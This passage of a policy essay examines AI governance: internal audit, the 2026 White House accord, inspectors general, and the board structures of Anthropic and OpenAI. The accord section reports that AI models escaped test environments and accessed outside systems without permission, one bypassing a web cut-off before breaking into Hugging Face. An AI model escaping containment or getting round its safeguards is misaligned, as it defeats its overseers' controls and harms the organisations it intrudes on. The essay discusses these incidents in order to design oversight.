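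A correlation of this kind could mean only that badly run companies have both weak controls and false accounts. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (2008), by Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues, provides somewhat stronger evidence of causation because it followed companies over time. Companies whose auditors confirmed that they had repaired their weaknesses went on to publish more reliable estimates of what they had earned and owed. In a 2015 study, Ege found that companies with better internal audit functions had less misconduct by managers, even after he allowed for the quality of the board and the outside auditor.

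The system works less well as an early warning. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) looked at companies that had to correct their published accounts because of faults in their controls. Only a minority had reported those faults while the accounts were still wrong, and companies that needed outside capital were less likely to have done so. This is a concern for AI because companies raising very large sums have a strong reason to describe their controls as sound. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors on the day the accord was signed.

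The best-known failure of internal checks was in banking. Most large banks had separate risk and audit departments before the 2008 financial crisis. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the three-line system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities were unclear, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue. At an AI developer, the counterparts of those revenue earners would be the researchers who build the models and the executives waiting to release them.

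### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, and on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI. Trump signed the accord and published it on his social media site. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX.

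Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg, who heads one of the companies concerned, reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's leader Xi Jinping and then drafted the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the dinner took place the week before the meeting, so he wrote the terms in about a week.

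Much of the text of the White House accord appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company made four commitments, which the signatories call layers of controls and audits. The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when government officials and the companies agreed on some. The White House announced those dates that evening.

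| What each company promised | Nearest equivalent for company accounts | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and keep it from entering outside systems in unintended ways | Internal controls over financial reporting | Process announced by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
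| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Risk department or internal audit | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Accounting firm | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of them | Audit committee | Committee to "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

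The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four commitments into law.

The clause about entering outside systems follows several recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories already had several of the promised safeguards. It adds that OpenAI's model had bypassed one of them, a mechanism meant to cut it off from the web, before breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

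The strongest argument for the accord comes from a New York Times report published on the day of the signing. According to Basu's summary of it, OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The warnings reached managers who wanted faster testing. If a separate team had been reporting to a board committee, the directors might have heard the warnings too. The executives might still have made the same decision, but they would have had to defend it.

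### What the accord leaves open

The accord is vague about the internal team, perhaps its most important part. Mascellino reads the clause as calling for a team that checks whether the controls work, while Deutscher reads it as calling for a dedicated team to manage them. A bank would give these jobs to different departments, because a person who runs a control has a motive to report that it works. The signatories also made the team responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed. If its members fix the problems themselves, they will later have to audit their own repairs. Under this wording, a company could meet the commitment by renaming its existing safety team.

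The signatories did not define what makes a committee independent either. Section 301 rules out directors who take consulting fees, and the exchanges enforce it. Under the accord, each company decides who counts as independent, and at some of these companies the founder strongly influences who sits on the board.

The order of the dates is also strange. Each company must hire its auditor by the end of December, but its minimum standards for controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors will agree to their work before anyone has settled what to measure. Deutscher mentions one possible standard, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 after consulting AI companies and business executives, but the accord does not commit the signatories to it. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and six companies now have under four weeks to find them.

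Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire a respected firm on 30 December and still have no findings a year later without breaking its promise. The published text also does not require the company to show the findings to the public or the government. The wording on the board committee is even weaker, as companies "will aim to" have it meet, according to the White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

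Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that nobody had announced a means of enforcing it. Although the accord requires outsiders to examine the companies' models, Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse, and did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices.

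On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would watch over the enterprise. The administration now has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It held the December meeting and can ask each company in January whether it met the dates. In Bovens's terms, the companies now have a forum that can question them, but the consequences are informal. An annoyed president can do a lot of harm to a company that depends on government contracts and permits. But such sanctions depend on his mood and interests, and other companies can't learn from them what they must do.

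State law may provide a firmer sanction. If Anthropic or Google writes the internal team and the board committee into its published safety framework, breaking that commitment violates California's act. From 2028, the yearly safety audit in Illinois would also test whether the company keeps the commitment. Developers are free to leave these commitments out, so a legislator could judge how seriously they take the accord by whether they include them.

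Opinion on the accord divides largely over whether it is a first step or a substitute for law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, believes that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the danger. The accord has the advantage of speed, since it will produce auditors a year before the Illinois audits can begin. Pascal's doubt is also reasonable, because the companies have made promises at the White House before.

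### The pledges of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangers, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to publish reports on what their models can do. There were no penalties for breaking these pledges either.

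In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

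These scores measure disclosure, so they may be too low. A company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it for fear of helping thieves, and score zero. But the outsiders who were supposed to rely on the pledge could not tell that company from one that had done nothing. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should publish how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

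By that measure, the 2026 accord is better in one respect. A commitment to hire an external auditor by 31 December is much easier to check than a promise to invest in security, and in January a journalist can ask all six companies to name their auditors. But outsiders still won't be able to tell whether the controls work unless the companies choose to publish what their auditors find. Membership is also voluntary, so a company can leave whenever the terms no longer suit it. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026, while Musk's xAI signed only in 2026.

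### The case for internal audit at AI developers

The developers' own safety frameworks show how much the accord would have to add. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared the published frameworks of twelve developers with 65 criteria taken from risk management in dangerous industries. The governance criteria include a senior risk officer with adequate resources, an internal audit function independent of decision-makers, and outside auditors. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would still have scored only 52%, so on many criteria no developer had a good practice for the others to copy.

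A low score means that outsiders can't hold the company to whatever its framework leaves out. The company may still be careful, since frameworks omit much of what companies do.

The responsible officer a developer names may not be independent enough to act as an auditor. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw how the company carried out the policy, approved model releases together with the chief executive, and received staff reports that the company was breaking the policy. The officer had to tell the board about serious breaches, but an employee who believed that a release had broken the rules would have been complaining to someone who had approved it. Anthropic also promised an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year. In a bank, the officer would belong to the risk department, and an internal auditor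 would examine the officer's decisions along with everyone else's.

The fullest argument for internal audit is Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and developers struggle to prevent harm once a model is in use. Directors therefore need to know whether the company's methods for finding and limiting danger work, but they hear mostly from the managers who run those methods. An internal audit team could find the practices that fail, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from worried employees.

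A hypothetical example shows what an internal audit team would add. A developer requires every test of an AI agent to run on machines cut off from the internet, and the safety team tells the board that the rule is in force. The internal auditor picks forty test runs at random from the past three months and reads the network records. In six of them the connection was open, because engineers had asked for exceptions and a busy manager had approved them all by return email. The auditor reports the six failures in forty to the board committee before any agent has attacked anyone, and the committee can now ask who may grant exceptions. An outside auditor could do the same work, but might not arrive for another eight months and would then need some weeks to learn where the records are.

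Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. Recognising bad practices is probably harder in AI than in finance. An accountant who joins a new company already knows what proper accounts look like, but the techniques for keeping AI agents under control are only a few years old. The best candidates for the job may also be the researchers whose work the audit team would examine. A developer could move some of them into audit for a year or two, provided they did not audit their former projects or return to a manager they had criticised.

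Capture is well documented elsewhere. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). More than half had been told to omit or change an important finding, and about half had been told to stay away from a high-risk area. They worked under professional standards that forbid such interference and reported, at least nominally, to audit committees. But they saw the chief executive every week and the committee perhaps four times a year.

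### What inspectors general add

The US government has tried a stronger version of internal audit. The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed an inspector general in each of twelve federal departments and agencies, and more than seventy federal bodies now have one. They work inside their agencies, audit spending, and investigate fraud and abuse. They can read agency records and demand documents from outsiders, such as contractors.

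An inspector general reports to both the agency head and Congress. The head generally supervises the inspector general but, apart from some exceptions for national security, may not stop an audit or investigation. Twice a year the inspector general writes a report, which the head must send to Congress within thirty days. The head must send reports of especially serious problems within seven days. The head may add comments but may not change the text. An agency head who receives a damaging report therefore knows that the committee that sets the agency's budget will soon read it too.

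In an ordinary company, internal audit has no second audience. The head of internal audit reports to a board committee, and if the directors choose to do nothing, the matter ends there unless someone breaks confidence or the law requires disclosure. This may be tolerable for a fraud on shareholders, since the directors represent the people who stand to lose. But if a release endangers people outside the company, even a fully independent internal auditor could report the danger accurately to a board that has decided to go ahead in its owners' interest.

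| | Head of internal audit at a listed company | Federal inspector general | Internal team under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the findings | Audit committee | Agency head and Congress | Board committee |
| Whether managers can stop an inquiry | Professional standards forbid it | The law forbids it, with some exceptions | Not specified |
| Who can dismiss the checker | The company, normally with the committee's approval | The president or agency head, after 30 days' notice to Congress | Not specified |

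Dual reporting makes enemies for the people who do it, so they need protection from dismissal. In September 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, told Congress that his superior was withholding a complaint that Atkinson considered urgent. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In April 2020 Trump gave Congress the required notice that he was dismissing Atkinson and put him on leave immediately. Dual reporting had brought the complaint to Congress's attention, but the notice period gave Atkinson almost no protection.

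In 2022 Congress strengthened the rule by requiring presidents to give detailed, case-specific reasons thirty days before removing an inspector general. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general by email with immediate effect. The emails cited changing priorities, and Congress received no notice. Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had plainly broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors because the president could give notice and dismiss them again thirty days later.

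The ruling shows how much the protection depended on Congress, which had required the president to explain himself and relied on its own members to object if the explanation was bad. When they did not object strongly enough, a court could confirm the violation but had little protection to restore. In any copy of this arrangement, a notice period will help only to the extent that the person notified is willing to act.

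It is hard to measure what inspectors general achieve when they are secure in their posts. They report potential savings of many times their budgets, but these figures include money that agencies would save only if they followed the inspectors' recommendations. Paul Light argued in *Monitoring Government* (1993) that inspectors general concentrate on catching rule violations after they happen, and give too little attention to designing programmes that are less prone to failure. An inspector at an AI developer would have to resist the same habit, because counting missed deadlines is easier than judging whether a test could have detected a dangerous model.

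### An inspector general inside an AI developer

European law already requires something comparable in private companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, many companies must appoint a data protection officer, who checks how the company handles personal information. The officer is usually an employee, reports to the highest level of management, and serves as the contact for the public regulator. The company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, and German law goes further, allowing dismissal only for serious cause. Europe's data protection authorities reported in 2024 that many officers lacked resources or had conflicting duties. Still, thousands of companies already employ someone who talks to the regulator, so the idea is less foreign to business than it may sound.

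An AI developer's inspector would need to report to a body with some power outside the company, as well as to the company itself. California's Office of Emergency Services is the most obvious candidate because it already receives developers' confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The company now writes these summaries alone. The legislature could require the inspector to read each summary before the company submits it and attach a signed comment, which managers could answer but not edit. The inspector would also need a way to report a grave danger within days, since models can improve noticeably in the three months between summaries.

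The inspector would need access to information that executives might prefer to keep private, such as test results for unreleased models, records of what AI agents did inside the company, and exceptions to the safety rules. The inspector should also be able to question any employee. The second audience must therefore be able to keep secrets. State emergency officials have some experience with this, though probably less than an intelligence agency.

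The events of 2025 suggest that a requirement to give notice before dismissing an inspector should come with a remedy. An inspector could serve a fixed term of perhaps five years, which the board committee could end early only for specified misconduct. The inspector would keep the job, the salary and access to company systems until the state agency had received the reasons for the dismissal and interviewed the inspector alone. If the company went ahead without notice, a court would have to reinstate the inspector. The company should also owe the salary for the rest of the term, so that fear of losing income would not keep an inspector from displeasing the company.

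Managers would object that people stop speaking openly when a colleague reports to the government. Engineers might discuss awkward subjects in person instead of in writing, and the inspector would then know less than an ordinary internal auditor. This drawback is real, and it is one reason to report only serious risks and broken rules to the government and leave minor faults to the board. It is a weaker argument against reporting to the government at all. Federal officials have worked beside inspectors general for nearly fifty years, and the inspectors' reports still include plenty of incriminating documents.

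A more troubling objection is that the outside body receiving an inspector's reports may have the wrong motives. A federal government that competes with China in AI, or buys the models for its armed forces, may not want to hear that a release should wait. It could also use the reports to punish a company whose chief executive had criticised the president. Sending the same report to two bodies with different interests, such as a state agency and a congressional committee, would make it harder for either to suppress it, although each extra reader raises the risk of a leak.

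None of this requires new technology, and the six signatories could adopt part of it when they form their internal teams this month. Each board could put in writing that only its independent committee may hire, pay or dismiss the head of the team, and that the head may speak to the outside auditor without a manager in the room. These terms would be weaker than a statute because the company could later withdraw them, but they would cost it almost nothing.

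## Who appoints the board: Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Internal auditors report to the board, so how their warnings are handled depends on who chose the directors. In most companies, shareholders choose them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given much of the power to choose directors to a separate body that is supposed to look after humanity's interests. Anthropic had to publish how its version works when it prepared to go public in the autumn of 2026.

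### What shareholders' votes protect

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors, usually every year and with one vote per share, and the directors hire, pay and dismiss the chief executive. Most of these elections have one candidate per seat, but a contested one can change a company. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded much larger investors to elect three of its candidates to the company's board. The fund argued that Exxon was losing money by failing to plan for a world that used less oil.

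Engine No. 1 needed the financial argument. Limited liability gives investors a reason to accept risks to other people, because the most they can lose is the value of their shares. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, the valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives for Anthropic. It could earn an extra $40 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance that the model will cause $10 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company. Shareholders' expected loss from the disaster is $15 billion, so they come out $25 billion ahead on average and have a financial reason to elect directors who favour the release, even though the expected damage to the world is $100 billion.

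### The public benefit corporation

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. The directors of such a corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

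In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than advisers thought it was worth, so its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they considered him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

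The directors could also have sold. Delaware judges accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and reached a result that some person of sound judgement might approve. A board could pass this test whether it released a risky model or held it back.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake would cost $30 billion. Once Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, about 27,000 shares would be enough at $74 each, the midpoint of the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A university endowment worried about AI could afford that, but the court would still judge the directors by a lenient test, and the directors owe no duty under this law to people a model might injure.

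More than thirty American states allow, but do not require, directors to consider employees, customers and communities when selling a company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examined more than a hundred sales to private equity firms under these laws. It found that directors had bargained for shareholders, executives and themselves, and had obtained very little for anyone else. Those companies had no charter purpose, so the comparison is imperfect. The listed public benefit corporations that ABC News names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are all much smaller than Anthropic and sell nothing as dangerous.

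### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic's founders seem to have doubted that a purpose clause was enough, because they also changed who elects the directors. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders' holding company also receives a single share just before the public offering closes.

| Class of share | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
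|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| F | The co-founders' holding company | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

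The trust has five seats and had four trustees in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

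Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its managers and investors, with no equity and no share of its profits. The rule forbids direct holdings of its stock. A company this large would soon enter the big stock indexes, so a trustee with an ordinary pension fund would probably own a little of it anyway, which seems harmless. The founders have much more at stake. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $3.6 billion at the middle of the price range.

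The founders' votes come from the single Class F share, so they keep control even if they give shares away, and the company cannot dilute that control by issuing new shares. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the number of founders in the holding company, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked shareholders to approve the arrangement.

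The trust's share does not expire, but others can change the trust. In 2023 Anthropic described a fail-safe that would let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, under the 2026 documents, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Outsiders learned much of this late. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) could report only that the trust filled four of seven board seats and could block important decisions, under terms the company had not disclosed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the agreements on the trust and the founders' share are now public exhibits. Securities law brought about this disclosure, although the law's purpose is to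 inform investors.

### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready. Its safety test results are ambiguous, and a competitor will release a similar model next month. The trust's four directors want to wait three months for more tests. The founders and nearly all investors want to release now.

Executives handle most releases, so someone first has to bring the question of a delay to the board. The trustees cannot order one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy, so they act mainly through the directors they choose. If the four directors put a delay to a vote, they win four to three. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, must then wait, and the directors can dismiss him if he refuses.

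An empty seat would change the result. The trust elects a majority of the *authorised* seats, but in early October it had not filled one of its four, vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three trust directors and three others on the board. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have released the model with his casting vote. The prospectus cover includes no information on whether the tie-break continues after the offering.

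With all seven seats filled, the founders' 50.1% does little to help them. Shareholders cannot order a Delaware board to release a product, and only the trust can remove its directors. Investors could sue, claiming the board gave too little weight to profit, but they would probably lose under the lenient test.

The founders' best option would be to change the trust, and they need the employees' support to do that. The employees could therefore decide the dispute, and much would depend on how large a majority they needed and how quickly they could vote. The cover of the prospectus gives neither detail, and says the trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove directors. On this reading, the trust's directors could delay the model for as long as it took to organise a vote, but could not hold out indefinitely against founders whom most employees supported.

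The suppliers have no vote, but they have other means of influence. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which the company has blacked out in the public copy. If a three-month delay for more tests would make Anthropic miss a target, the four directors would have to choose between running those tests and keeping some of the money that pays for its chips.

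### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI has already had a dispute of this kind, when investors had less say over its board than they will have over Anthropic's. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, which the charity's board controlled. Investors in the subsidiary could not elect directors, and OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

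On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave the public no examples. Although Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, Microsoft's executives learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Some employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

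No court or shareholder had overruled OpenAI's directors. They had full legal authority over the company, but nearly everything of value in it could have moved to Microsoft within weeks. Employees could leave for jobs at Microsoft, and investors could refuse to provide more money.

The directors won some concessions. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024 and accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct did not require his removal. The directors had also prepared badly, and a board that had lined up a credible successor and published its evidence might have kept enough of the staff to stand by its decision. One episode therefore cannot prove that formal power is worthless, but directors who block a release will probably need the support of the people who built the model.

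Anthropic's employees would have the same choice. They lose their Class E votes if they join a competitor, but those votes have no financial value, so the rule would do little to keep them from leaving. But Anthropic gives its staff a formal way to vote against the trust, which might let both sides settle a dispute without anyone threatening to leave.

### OpenAI's foundation after 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, so it has more formal power than Anthropic's trust.

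Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, could review OpenAI's restructuring because state law makes them guardians of charitable assets. They agreed, on several conditions, not to oppose it. One condition is that the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is much stricter than the usual rule, which has directors balance the two.

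The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can require further precautions or halt a release, even when the release meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a board member. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

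If the dispute over the ambiguous tests arose at OpenAI, the committee could stop the release without winning a vote of the company's board. But at first almost everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, and the conditions required only two foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. Directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to overrule a release they have already approved for the company. The foundation also gains when the company's value rises, because it owned 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. It can spend that money on good causes, which may make the money harder to turn down.

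| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors | The trust elects a majority, the founders in effect elect the rest | The foundation elects all of them |
| Who chooses the trustees or foundation directors | Those already in office | Those already in office |
| That body's claim on profits | None | About 26% in October 2025 |
| Who can halt a release | A majority of the board | The board or the foundation's safety committee |
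| Who outside can intervene | Shareholders who meet the threshold, in court | The two attorneys general, and such shareholders |

### Devices from political constitutions

Both designs resemble the separation of powers. James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that each branch needs both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. Senators defend the Senate partly because their own careers depend on its standing. Anthropic's trustees have the means but perhaps not much of a motive. Their lack of a financial stake keeps them from favouring profit, but a trustee who lets a bad decision pass also loses only reputation. OpenAI's overlapping boards have a more basic problem, because a board cannot check another that consists of the same people.

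Constitutions also stagger appointments so that one election cannot replace everyone. A third of US senators face election every two years, and governors of the Federal Reserve serve overlapping 14-year terms. Anthropic's board will adopt a structure like the Senate's, with three groups serving three-year terms, only after the founders' share has gone. KSL describes this structure as once popular for stopping hostile takeovers. The trustees have one-year terms. If some of them came under pressure from the company, or grew tired of arguing with it, the trust's entire membership could change within a year. Longer, staggered terms would protect the trust better.

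Entrenchment makes the most important rules harder to change than ordinary ones. Amending the US Constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and Germany's constitution forbids some amendments altogether. Under Delaware's default rules, a public benefit corporation can drop that status by a simple majority of the votes, and the founders' votes alone would be enough. But the board must first propose the change, so the trust's directors can refuse. That protection is lost if the founders and employees rewrite the trust first. A trust that nobody could amend would also be dangerous, because nobody could repair it if its members became careless or corrupt.

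### Insulated from whom?

The best argument for insulating a board is that the people who would otherwise elect it have the wrong incentives. Legislators in many countries have accepted a similar argument for letting central bankers set interest rates without political approval, because a government facing an election is tempted to cut rates and leave the inflation to its successor. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation without visibly slower growth.

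Charitable foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that such companies borrow less, keep their managers longer and survive longer than others. The foundations can also act firmly. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's foundation, which has about 77% of the votes, forced out the chairman and six other directors over a commercial complaint, that the company was changing too slowly. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. These results show that insulated companies can do well for their owners, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the companies do less harm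 to strangers.

Insulating a board from investors also removes one of the few groups that can dismiss it, and neither company has replaced them with an outside electorate. Anthropic's public investors cannot outvote the founders, and the trustees answer mainly to one another. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trust also elected both directors on Anthropic's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. This committee is the obvious candidate for the board committee promised in the White House accord.

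The public has to rely on the judgement of a few people it did not choose. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its members' careers support this view. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was among the first trustees in 2023, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 came from AI research. The trustees could hire experts, but they would still find it hard to contradict the company's scientists about an ambiguous test. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the offering to put more pressure on the structure.

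Central bankers are insulated from political pressure but still have to account for their decisions. The chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to Congress twice a year, and anyone can look up the inflation rate to help judge the Fed's work. Anthropic's trustees could similarly publish a yearly report on which directors they elected and why, what warnings they received, and whether they objected to any release. The company already has to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, so the trustees would have something to report. They could also answer questions from a legislative committee, in private where secrecy requires it.

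Testimony would give the trustees a forum in Bovens's sense, but the forum would still need some power over them. OpenAI's arrangement is better here, since the attorneys general can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose. However, they are elected politicians with their own motives. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop a charitable trust from selling the chocolate maker Hershey, a sale that was unpopular in the company's home town. Denmark gives the job to a permanent authority, which supervises the foundations that own companies, must approve changes to their charters and can remove board members who fail in their duties. An American state could do the same for any trust or foundation that controls a large frontier developer. The authority would let the trustees choose directors and step in only when they ignored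 the purpose of the trust or foundation.

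## Personal liability of directors and officers

However they are chosen, directors mostly risk the company's money rather than their own, and so do the executives they supervise. In accounting, food and banking, legislators and judges have tried to change this by holding individuals accountable for failures in their area. The question of individual accountability arose for AI in 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers and journalists reported that employees had warned executives months earlier.

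### Why a company may ignore a fine

The same limit on losses that can tempt shareholders to favour a risky release also weakens fines. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a precaution that removes the risk for $0.5 billion is worth buying. But if the developer is worth $20 billion, it cannot lose more than that. Its own expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, so it saves an expected $0.3 billion by skipping the precaution. A higher fine would not change this, because the company already loses everything if the disaster happens.

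Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the damages "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such defendants take too little care and have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the premium would cover damages they could not otherwise be made to pay.

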